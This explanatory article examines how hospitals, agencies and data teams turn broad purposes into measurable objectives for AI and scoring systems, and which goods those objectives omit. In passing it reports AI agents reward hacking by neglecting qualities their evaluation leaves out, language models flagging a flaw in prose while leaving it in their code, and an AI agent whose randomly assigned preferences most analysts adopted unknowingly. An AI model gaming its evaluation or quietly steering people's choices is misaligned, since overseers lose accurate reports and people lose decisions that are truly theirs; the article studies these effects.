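# Which values institutions leave out when they set objectives for AI systems

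## From an organisation's purpose to the quantity a system optimises

Hospitals, insurers, schools, benefits agencies and content platforms use software to help decide who gets a nurse's visit, which claim needs a second look, what grade a pupil receives and which post appears first. The software works on numbers, so someone first has to turn a broad purpose into an objective, which is a quantity the system can predict, raise or lower. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and answers for its purpose, even if an outside company wrote the code.

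Every objective is narrower than the purpose behind it. An omitted good is something that the organisation or the people the system affects value, but that the objective leaves out. Many omissions do no damage because a doctor or another department looks after the missing good, but some have done a great deal of damage. The systems range from machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict new cases, to scoring formulas that a clerk could work out on paper. Both require someone to choose what to count.

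Turning a purpose into a running system involves up to seven choices: how to state the purpose, what construct to aim at, which target variable to predict, what training loss to minimise, where to set the decision threshold, what performance targets to give the staff, and what to pay the vendor for. A hypothetical hospital can illustrate all seven. It has 10,000 patients and a small team of nurses who visit, phone and coordinate care for people with complicated illnesses. The hospital wants the nurses to reach its sickest patients.

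### From purpose to label

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a 1975 management article, calls vague, inoffensive statements such as "help our sickest patients" official goals. Operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other goals the organisation will ignore. The hospital's operative goal might be to reach patients who are likely to get worse in the next twelve months, using the nurses it already has. That goal would exclude a patient whose severe pain is steady, before anyone has opened a database.

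Next the hospital has to define need. Health need, like learning, is a construct, something an organisation cares about but cannot observe directly. It might mean pain, danger of death, the number of chronic conditions, or the capacity to benefit from a nurse. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Center for Applied AI, Chicago Booth, 2021) tells health organisations to write down their ideal target before they use any data, because that target embodies their values.

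To train a model, however, an organisation has to turn its ideal into a target variable, a recorded outcome for the model to predict. The value of that outcome for a single case is the case's label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good employees from a pile of applications. The company could define a good employee as one who sells the most, or as one who is never late. If poorer people live further from work and get stuck in traffic, the lateness label counts against them even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

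The hospital's records include bills but have no column for need, so the data team chooses a yes-or-no label for whether a patient will be among the costliest 5% next year. Spending is now a measurable quantity used in place of a construct, need, which makes it a proxy.

How good a proxy is it? Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that computer scientists tend to treat the proxy and the construct as one thing, and that many of the known harms of such systems enter through the gap between them. Their remedy comes from the social sciences. Construct validity is how far a measure captures the construct it stands for, and they insist that it is a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with evidence. They break it into seven aspects:

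- Face validity: do the measurements look plausible?
- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole of the construct, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other, established measures of the same thing?
- Discriminant validity: does it track some different construct by accident?
- Predictive validity: does it forecast related facts that did not go into it?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support substantive hypotheses about the construct?
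- Consequential validity: what happens to people when an organisation uses it?

Spending passes the first of these easily, since sick people do cost more. It does badly on content validity because, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, a patient's costs reflect access to care as well as health. If two patients are equally ill, but one lives beside the hospital and the other works nights and rarely sees a doctor, they get different labels. The model can still predict those labels very accurately, so its accuracy figures won't reveal the problem. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a statistical check that compares an algorithm's errors across several variables to test whether the algorithm is predicting the intended construct or another one.

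A subtler fault is that the records include patients whom the nurses have already helped. These patients did better as a result, so in the records they look like people who never needed help. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. Let $X$ stand for what the hospital knows about a patient, $Y$ for the recorded outcome and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without the programme. The hospital wants the expected value $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, but a model that learns from all its records estimates $E[Y \mid X]$. If the records contain everything that influenced both the nurses' choices and the outcomes, the hospital can fix this simply by training only on patients who did not get the help.

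Language models are now used to help make these choices, and they often miss the problem. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for healthcare, child welfare and employment. Without a hint, none of the six models in the first round handled decision dependency in the healthcare or child-welfare tasks. Five newer models handled it in 2% of healthcare responses and 23% of child-welfare ones, and their explanations often mentioned the problem even though their code didn't correct it. Full instructions raised the rate to 99–100%. Human review may not catch the remaining errors. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

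Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't settle whether patients should be ranked by risk. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has a 60% chance of a crisis this year, which the nurses could reduce to 58%, and a patient with heart failure has a 30% chance, which they could reduce to 15%. Ranking by risk puts the cancer patient first, while ranking by benefit, $E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$, where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes with and without the programme, puts the heart-failure patient first. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, note that ranking by risk protects the worst-off and is easier to estimate, while ranking by benefit achieves more average improvement with scarce resources. They leave the choice to the organisation, but want it to argue the choice openly rather than accept the default of a tool it bought.

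### From label to action

The training loss is the penalty that a learning procedure is designed to minimise. It is usually an average over all cases, so errors on a small group have little effect on it. If 30 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare disease, the model can predict badly for all 30 and the average will barely change. The form of the penalty also affects which errors count most. If the team had asked for spending in pounds and penalised the square of each error, one error of £50,000 would count as much as 2,500 errors of £1,000, and the procedure would mostly reduce errors on the extreme bills. The hospital's own loss is different. According to Raji and colleagues, an organisation's loss depends on what its staff decided and what then happened to people, not on the distance between a prediction and a label.

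What comes out of training is a probability for each patient. The decision threshold turns it into a flag: above the line a nurse gets an alert, below it nothing happens. Two sorts of error follow. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly passes over. With invented counts for two thresholds, the hospital's year might look like this:

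| | Threshold at 25% | Threshold at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high-cost (true positives) | 350 | 450 |
| Flagged, not high-cost (false positives) | 450 | 1,050 |
| Passed over, high-cost (false negatives) | 150 | 50 |
| Passed over, not high-cost (true negatives) | 9,050 | 8,450 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At the 25% threshold, the system classifies 9,400 patients correctly. A system that flagged nobody would classify 9,500 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when high-cost patients are rare. Lowering the threshold to 10% finds another 100 high-cost patients and adds 600 false alarms, six for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of missing one high-cost patient is weighed against the harm of six false alarms, which can't be decided from data alone.

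A threshold amounts to an answer all the same. For a patient with risk $p$, flagging carries an expected harm of $(1-p) \times H_{FP}$, the harm of a false positive, and passing over carries $p \times H_{FN}$, the harm of a false negative. The two are equal at

$$p = \frac{H_{FP}}{H_{FP} + H_{FN}}$$

and that is where the line belongs. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2026 paper on screening for opioid misuse, works through the values: a threshold of 10% implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, 25% implies three times, and 50% implies that they are equally bad. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* has a homelier version, a clinician who is willing to perform up to ten biopsies to find one cancer and so operates at 10%.

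In practice, the choice of threshold also depends on the size of the workforce. The 2025 guide *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes clinical teams choosing from a table that lists the number of alerts and the share of cases caught at each threshold, and weighing feasibility alongside performance. If the invented hospital has enough nurses for 800 patients, it will set the threshold at 25%, whatever its doctors think about the relative harm of missing someone.

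Real systems can miss many true cases and also raise many false alarms. Raji and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported AUC was above 0.80. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When outside researchers checked the tool, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged so many others that staff grew tired of the alerts.

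Counts like these are also limited because they score the system against the label. A very ill patient who costs little because they cannot get appointments is counted among the hospital's 8,450 or 9,050 true negatives, as someone the system classified correctly.

### Staff targets and vendor payments

To check that staff are using the list of flagged patients, the hospital's managers tell nurses to phone 90% of those patients within two days. Nurses can meet this target by making short calls to people who answer the first time and putting off anyone who is hard to reach. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reported the same problem in an employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and useless. Rating them by placements instead led staff to work on the clients who were easiest to place, which is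 known as creaming. Kerr found an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The last link is the contract. Suppose the hospital pays its vendor a share of any fall in the flagged patients' spending. People who have had an unusually expensive year tend to cost less the next year with or without a nurse, so the vendor earns most by flagging patients who were about to recover anyway. Campbell described a real contract of this type in Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors, who used teaching machines, according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that test, which is hard to fault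 as a reading of the contract. Kerr gives another example from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 cases in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. That figure is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the fee caused the verdicts, since families may mostly have brought clear cases.

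None of this depends on machine learning, and general statements of it existed by the mid-1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart had seen central banks choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked inflation best, and the relationship then break down, most severely for the chosen measure. Goodhart's law, as Goodhart (2006) worded it, is that a pattern seen in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It began as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. Campbell's law is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

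Kerr's folly is to reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws describe a measure that was sound until people started using it as a target, whereas Kerr's insurer paid for the wrong thing from the start, and nobody had to cheat. The hospital's use of spending as a label is a case of Kerr's folly, while its vendor contract risks the distortion that Campbell's law describes.

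### How a good goes missing

Some benefits never enter an organisation's records. A patient's husband may sleep properly for the first time in a year because a nurse now answers the phone, but no hospital form records this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those, such as detailed health needs, that an organisation could measure if it overcame practical barriers. The hospital's excuse for using bills is a practical barrier, which money and effort could remove.

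The records reflect other goods inaccurately, as the hospital's bills reflect need. Jacobs and Wallach give an example without machine learning. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so a worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

An organisation can also measure a good accurately and give it no weight. The hospital may send every patient a questionnaire about pain but train its model on spending alone. Coston and colleagues (2022) give the example of child-welfare screening, where officials may want to reduce both immediate danger and the long-term risk of neglect, in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. A model that predicts only one of these ignores the other, even if there is good data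 on it. Kerr raised the possibility that such gaps are sometimes deliberate, because the rewarder is getting what it wants while claiming to want something else.

Each fault needs a different repair. An unmeasured good needs new data, a distorted one needs a better label, and one with no weight needs somebody with authority to give it some. Choosing the wrong repair can make things worse. For example, putting more weight on a bad measure of need sends more nurses to the wrong patients.

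### What automation adds

A nurse with a paper list can ring a patient who is not on it, but software applies the same rule to every patient, and a vendor can sell that rule to hundreds of hospitals. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, a title adapted from Kerr's, that algorithms that predict a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, by a mechanism that is harder to detect than others in the literature. Consistency does have benefits, and Raji and colleagues list reducing arbitrary variation among the reasons organisations give for buying these systems. But fifty nurses make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a shared formula repeats one mistake, always against the same people.

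Software also searches more extensively. Learning procedures and ranking systems try enormous numbers of options and keep whatever scores best on the measured quantity, including options that score well because they sacrifice something unmeasured. Theorists have since formalised this tendency. People also respond to the software. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a system that learns from clean records and then judges people who can alter their own data at a known cost. The system's predictions go wrong systematically, even though the original records were sound.

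## How data teams choose a target variable

Researchers who have watched or interviewed data teams report that a team usually starts from the records it already has and changes the question until those records are enough to answer it. This is close to the reverse of the order given in measurement textbooks, which is to define the construct, design a way to measure it, and then collect the data.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the closest view of how data teams choose a target variable. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist in the central data team of a large American e-commerce and media company. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

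### From a good lead to a credit score of 500

The project belonged to CarCorp, a pseudonym for a subsidiary that collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores or short credit histories. CarCorp sells those details, known as leads, to car dealers. Dealers who receive poor leads stop buying them, so a manager wanted to use data science to improve lead quality.

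Staff disagreed about what made a sales lead good. Some judged it by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which depends on whether the dealer can finance the purchase. Each dealer has its own rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

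Matching required records of dealers' past decisions, but dealers had little to gain from sharing them, so few did. The data scientists urged the business team to start collecting these records. Meanwhile, the two teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had and chose credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. But CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law did not let it obtain exact scores without each person's consent. The task became predicting the score range for the remaining leads.

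The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. The team simplified the target again, to a yes-or-no label for whether a person's score was above 500. But many records fell in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500, and the models did little better than chance on them. Free tax data for each postcode didn't help. The data scientist could not tell whether a paid dataset would help without buying it. The company did not buy it and halted the project two months later.

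The team had to move from matching to credit scores, and then to the 500 line, because data were missing or awkward. Nobody defended either change as a better account of what CarCorp wanted, yet both altered who might get a loan. Nearly everyone has some chance of reaching a dealer under matching, but a person with a score of 480 might never reach one under the 500 line, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not treat matching as clearly fairer, because it would copy any prejudice in dealers' past approvals. They report that the staff did not debate these consequences. No version of the target measured whether the borrower could afford the loan.

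The target also changed how people remembered the goal. A business analyst who later explained the failure talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, and didn't mention lead quality, which was the original problem.

### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for similar behaviour across more projects. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Participants first described a model they had built and how they had chosen its target. They then worked through an invented task, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". They picked an outcome from a supplied list and reconsidered it after seeing how accurately a model could predict each one.

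Bricolage is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is to hand. The participants did this while juggling five criteria:

- Validity: how far the target captures the construct.
- Predictive performance: how closely the predictions match the recorded outcomes.
- Simplicity: how easily the team can explain and maintain the model.
- Portability: how well the definition carries over to another clinic or school district.
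- Resource requirements: what the target costs to collect and keep up.

These criteria often conflict. The head of an essay-scoring team gave up a model with several targets, which might have been more valid, because its code was too fragile to run in schools across the country. A data scientist at an online tutoring company did not want to collect more test scores because extra tests would take time from an already crowded school calendar. The data scientist accepted a weaker measure to protect teaching time, which the model left out.

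When a target failed on one of the criteria, participants reached for one of five strategies:

- Piggybacking is borrowing a formulation from earlier work. The essay-scoring team adopted the measure of accuracy most prominent in its field, and got a model that almost never awarded the top mark of six. Some students wrote 30 to 60 attempts trying to get it.
- Composing is combining several outcomes into one target. A data scientist who wanted to predict "academic work ethic" first predicted students' grades from their admissions test scores, then treated the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic.
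- Swapping is changing the outcome. A researcher who was predicting complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function.
- Bridging is predicting a cheap, plentiful outcome and checking it against a scarce, trusted one. The tutoring company had reading-test scores from only a few schools, so it used pupils' performance on an early lesson as a stand-in and compared the two where it had both.
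- Refining is adjusting a definition in small steps. A data scientist and a vet rewrote the rules for identifying animal diseases 20 to 30 times, and stopped when about 10% of cases were still wrong.

Using the gap between a student's grades and test scores to measure work ethic is risky, because the gap also reflects illness, a job after school, and anything else that lowers grades. The data scientist did have some evidence for the measure. Students with low scores for work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and those with high scores were more likely to stay on and graduate. But a student who leaves college to support a family would also fit the graduation pattern.

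Only one participant described abandoning a project over a flaw in the target's design. The model was meant to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The problem did not show in the accuracy figures. The data scientist found it by thinking about how patients had come to be in the dataset, and learned only later of a biostatistics method that would have suited the data.

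### Flexible about validity, strict about accuracy

Guerdan and colleagues found that participants compromised more readily on some of the five criteria than on others. Participants often accepted a less valid target if it made the model simpler or cheaper, especially when they thought the stakes were low, but several held to a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead.

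AU-ROC is another abbreviation for AUC, the measure reported earlier for the sepsis tool. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of other cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. An AU-ROC of 0.7 means the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen other case 70% of the time.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a hard cut-off for accuracy but not for validity because accuracy is a single number, while validity has to be argued from several kinds of evidence. There is no agreed basis for choosing the cut-off. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point to a study of the hiring software HireVue that treats anything above 0.60 as fairly good, without evidence for that figure.

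When data teams hold a fixed minimum for accuracy but a flexible one for validity, they limit which outcomes can become a system's objective. They never consider an outcome that nobody recorded. If an outcome was recorded for only a few people, they use a stand-in, as happened with reading tests. They also replace outcomes that are recorded but hard to predict, as happened with heart disease, even though a heart attack matters just as much to a diabetic patient whether or not a model can predict it.

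Invented figures for the hospital in the previous section show how the filter can pick the worse target. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Say the hospital's model can predict spending with a correlation of 0.6, and spending has a correlation of 0.4 with real need. A questionnaire about how patients cope at home has a correlation of 0.8 with need, but the model can predict its results with a correlation of only 0.4. If each prediction is related to need only through its own label, the correlations multiply:

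$$\text{spending: } 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24 \qquad \text{questionnaire: } 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

The questionnaire would rank patients better by need, but a team that compares only the two figures, 0.6 for spending and 0.4 for the questionnaire, will choose spending. Nobody observes need directly, so the link between a label and need is harder to estimate and easy to leave out of the comparison.

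Minimum standards for accuracy are useful because a model that can barely predict its target allocates help almost at random, which Wang and colleagues count among the harms of these systems. But the other criteria have no such minimum. In several projects, Guerdan and colleagues saw signs of what they call standard erosion, in which a team relaxes its standard for validity over successive versions to gain accuracy or simplicity. They recommend that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start, and drop the project if no target meets them all.

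They reject the stricter remedy of making teams fix the target before training any model. In their view, this would stop people from discovering what their data can support, and would not give them better data. Their position differs somewhat from the Chicago Booth playbook, which tells organisations to write down the ideal target first. The two approaches are compatible if teams keep the written ideal and test each substitute against it, whereas at CarCorp the goal itself changed with each substitute.

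### Success criteria that nobody wrote down

Teams can hold a target only to a standard that someone has stated. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) followed a Brazilian government project for 15 months to see where its standards came from. Brazil's national participation platform has collected more than 60,000 proposals from citizens since 2023, too many for officials to read. The project team was building software to sort them by theme. The label was a category rather than a future event, but someone still had to define the categories and decide what would count as a good result.

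The researchers gathered all 43 of the project's documents, scripts and presentations, reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from them, and interviewed six people who had worked on the project. They counted an item as formalised if a task description or a meeting note stated it.

| | Reconstructed | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| Functions the software must perform | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities it must have | 12 | 6 |
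| Conditions for accepting a piece of work | 23 | 13 |
| Ways of evaluating the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

One interviewee expected a high rate of correct classifications but admitted that nobody had defined how high. Nobody evaluated whether the categories were useful to the officials meant to rely on them. The team took the categories from a standard federal vocabulary. The government director who oversaw the work considered it merely the best one available and called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". The team limited each proposal to two categories for simplicity, although it knew that a proposal could belong to three or four.

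Ease of measurement also helped shape the task. The team started with software that groups similar proposals without preset categories, but it was hard to judge objectively whether the groups were good. They switched to software that learns from examples people had already labelled, partly because they could then calculate its accuracy.

This is a single case, and the lead researcher worked on the team, conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis. The 40% overall rate also depends on how the researchers divided the material into requirements. The people building the system had no written definition of success. Someone on the government side may have recorded one, but few of the documents came from there.

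### When a language model writes the analysis

Data scientists now hand some of these choices to language models. Zhang and Coston's experiment, introduced in the previous section, tested whether models detect that past help has altered the outcomes in the records. Each request described a prediction problem, explained the columns of a dataset, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. The requests came in seven versions, from no hint to a full specification. Eleven models answered each version 30 times for each of four datasets from the three fields, which gave 9,240 responses. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores on the main measure matched one researcher's in 104 of 105 checked responses from the newer models.

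Without a hint, models did far better on employment than on healthcare or child welfare. On employment, the six older models handled the problem in 20% of responses and the five newer ones in 78%. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment dataset was in the models' training data, because it is famous among researchers who study cause and effect. If so, the low rates in the other two fields better indicate how models handle an unfamiliar problem.

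The newer models did much better when the request included a brief explanation, in ordinary language, of how the programme affects people and when staff would use the predictions. With this explanation, they wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, compared with only 51–57% for the older models. This is encouraging for analysts who know enough to supply it.

Reading the model's commentary helps only sometimes. In 86 of 150 child-welfare responses without a hint, the newer models mentioned the problem but left it in the code. Of those 86 responses, 63 warned that the code was not estimating what would happen without intervention.

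Even suitable code relies on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both who got help and how they fared. If nurses chose patients who sounded frightened on the phone, and no column records that, the correction fails. When Zhang and Coston told the models which procedure to use, any assumption of this kind appeared in only 2.4% of the older models' responses that followed the procedure, and in 21% of the newer models'.

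The requests in the experiment specified the outcome to predict, so it did not test whether a model would flag a bad proxy. In healthcare the outcome was cost, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is an imperfect stand-in for need. A model could get a perfect score by predicting spending for the right group of patients.

People may not raise the missing objection either. The 92% figure quoted earlier comes from a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), in which fifty analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. One decision was the outcome measure, which *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes as a choice between crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent. Across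 all four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The trial deliberately offered two defensible options, so it does not show that analysts would follow an agent in choosing an indefensible target. But choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar means deciding what the cooperative values, and for most of the analysts a coin toss settled it. If many organisations use the same agent, the target it usually favours could become their common target without anyone having argued for it.

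### How common the faults are

Wang and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out whether the same faults recur in deployed systems. They examined predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing decisions about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 news reports, academic papers, data-science competitions and other sources, found 47 likely examples, and selected eight for close study. In each of the eight, they found at least partial evidence of all seven faults on their list, including a mismatch between the target variable and the construct it was meant to represent.

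Wang and colleagues list what each system is meant to measure and the target it predicts. In several, the target records what an institution did, and only indirectly what happened to the person. A tool used in American courts predicts re-arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses foster placement or repeated referrals as a proxy for maltreatment. Facebook's suicide-risk system predicts whether a reviewer would judge someone to be at high risk, and a healthcare tool predicts the cost of care. Institutions keep good records of their own actions, so those actions are readily available as labels.

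The choice of target can also narrow the actions an institution considers. If a court predicts who will miss a hearing, the obvious use of the prediction is to detain those people. Wang and colleagues argue that this draws attention away from measures that would help people attend.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the developer should have to justify any such system, and that it should count as illegitimate without a good justification. But Johnson and Zhang point out that the usual alternative is a set of crude eligibility rules with vague goals, which nobody tests and which interest groups can bend in their own favour. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that agencies could test their rules,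 that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning, and that none of the cases they examined resembled the umbrella example.

The reply to Johnson and Zhang is only partly convincing. Agencies could test their rules, but Wang and colleagues concede that agencies rarely do, because such tests are slow and expensive. A mismatch between target and construct is also a matter of degree, and caseworkers' judgements have it as well. To show that a system should be abandoned, a critic has to compare its mismatch with that of whatever would replace it. The abstract of the 2024 journal version of Wang and colleagues' paper drops the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and describes predictive optimisation as failing "on its own terms", which shifts the emphasis to the developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

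These studies can't be used to estimate how common any practice is among data teams. Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems because they were consequential, widespread and well documented, so a finding that holds for all eight is weak evidence about the other 39, let alone about systems that no journalist has written about. Passi and Barocas chose the CarCorp project because problem formulation was especially visible in it. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and relied on what participants remembered and were willing to describe. Even if their 15 participants had been a random sample and five had reported a practice, the true share among all data scientists could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

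Several of these studies also share authors. Barocas co-wrote both the CarCorp study and *Against Predictive Optimization*, and he, Guerdan and Coston all worked with Liu and others on the paper about prediction and intervention. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same findings.

Interviews and fieldwork are good for learning how a target changes and what the people involved thought they were doing. To measure how often targets change, researchers would need a complete list of projects from a defined population, such as every model a health service commissioned in a year, with the targets each team considered and dropped. A register of deployed systems would not be enough, because it would omit both CarCorp's credit-score model and the coeliac model.

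## What optimisation does to goods the objective omits

An omitted good is at risk when it competes with the measured one for the same time, money or attention, and somebody pushes hard to improve the measured one. Economists showed this for human employees in the early 1990s, and computer scientists have since extended the analysis to software. Many omitted goods are unharmed. For example, ranking patients by expected spending doesn't make a hospital's meals worse.

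### Paying for one task out of two

The economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) was built to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and reward it. The same issue arose in a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill the basic skills in the tests. The model showed when the opponents would be right.

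In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, $t_1$, and higher-order thinking, $t_2$. The school values both but can measure only basic skills, with some error. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured skill, and the effort costs the teacher $C(t_1, t_2)$. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus for the school is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

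Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the school gains from a little more effort on each task, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. The teacher's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the measurement error. The important term is $C_{12}$, the amount that effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other.

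Suppose that $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1 and there is no measurement error, so the denominator is 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus is 1. If they compete, with $C_{12} = 0.5$, it falls to 0.5, and if they help each other, with $C_{12} = -0.5$, it rises to 1.5. The school measures basic skills perfectly in all three cases, so the only reason to pay less for them is the effect on the task it can't measure.

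Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder whose work is worthless without some unmeasured care, and who can shift attention freely between care and finishing on time. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the effort away from care. A fixed wage works better because the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway and has no reason to refuse to divide it as the homeowner asks. They also write that "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and an employer can forbid competing activities or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

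The fixed wage relies on a person who will do some unrewarded work, which software that only maximises a score will not do. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI agents that training may have led to pursue the true purpose to some extent. A share $\lambda$ of an agent's behaviour follows the evaluation score and the rest follows the purpose. They proved that an agent with limited effort will never put more than the ideal amount into a quality that the evaluation omits, and will usually put in less, whatever method its developers used to train it. The proof assumes that effort on one quality never improves another.

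Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and each pair that interacts adds something to check. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero.

### Ten staff hours

A small example shows the size of the loss and how cheaply an organisation can avoid most of it. An office has ten staff hours to divide between speed, $x$, and explaining its decisions, $y$. The true value of its work is

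$$V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 10$$

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first hour of explanation does more good than the tenth. An even split gives a value of 4.47, which is the best possible. If the objective is $\sqrt{x}$ alone, all ten hours go to speed and the value drops to 3.16. Now suppose the office keeps the same narrow objective but requires a minimum number of hours for explanation:

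| Minimum hours for explanation | Hours left for speed | $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ | Share of the loss recovered | $\ln x + \ln y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 0% | no lower limit |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 3.79 | 48% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 64% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 82% | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 100% | 3.22 |

A minimum of two hours recovers about 82% of the loss, and the office can set it without knowing the formula for $V$. A rough minimum does well because the first hours are worth the most. But a minimum that is too high also does harm. Eight hours gives 4.24 again, this time because too much speed is lost. The rule also protects only hours, which are a proxy for explanation, so staff could comply by spending two hours reading out a standard paragraph.

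Concern for the true purpose can have the same effect as a rule. If $\lambda$ is one half in Wang and Huang's model, and speed has the same value in the score as it does to the office, the agent maximises $\sqrt{x} + 0.5\sqrt{y}$. It will spend eight hours on speed and two on explanation, even without a required minimum.

The effect of a target also depends on the starting point. Suppose the office currently spends two hours on speed and eight on explanation, which is worth 4.24. As a speed target shifts hours towards speed, the value rises to 4.47 at an even split, then falls to 4.24 at eight hours of speed and 3.16 at ten. A trial that ended at the even split would correctly show that the target had improved the service overall.

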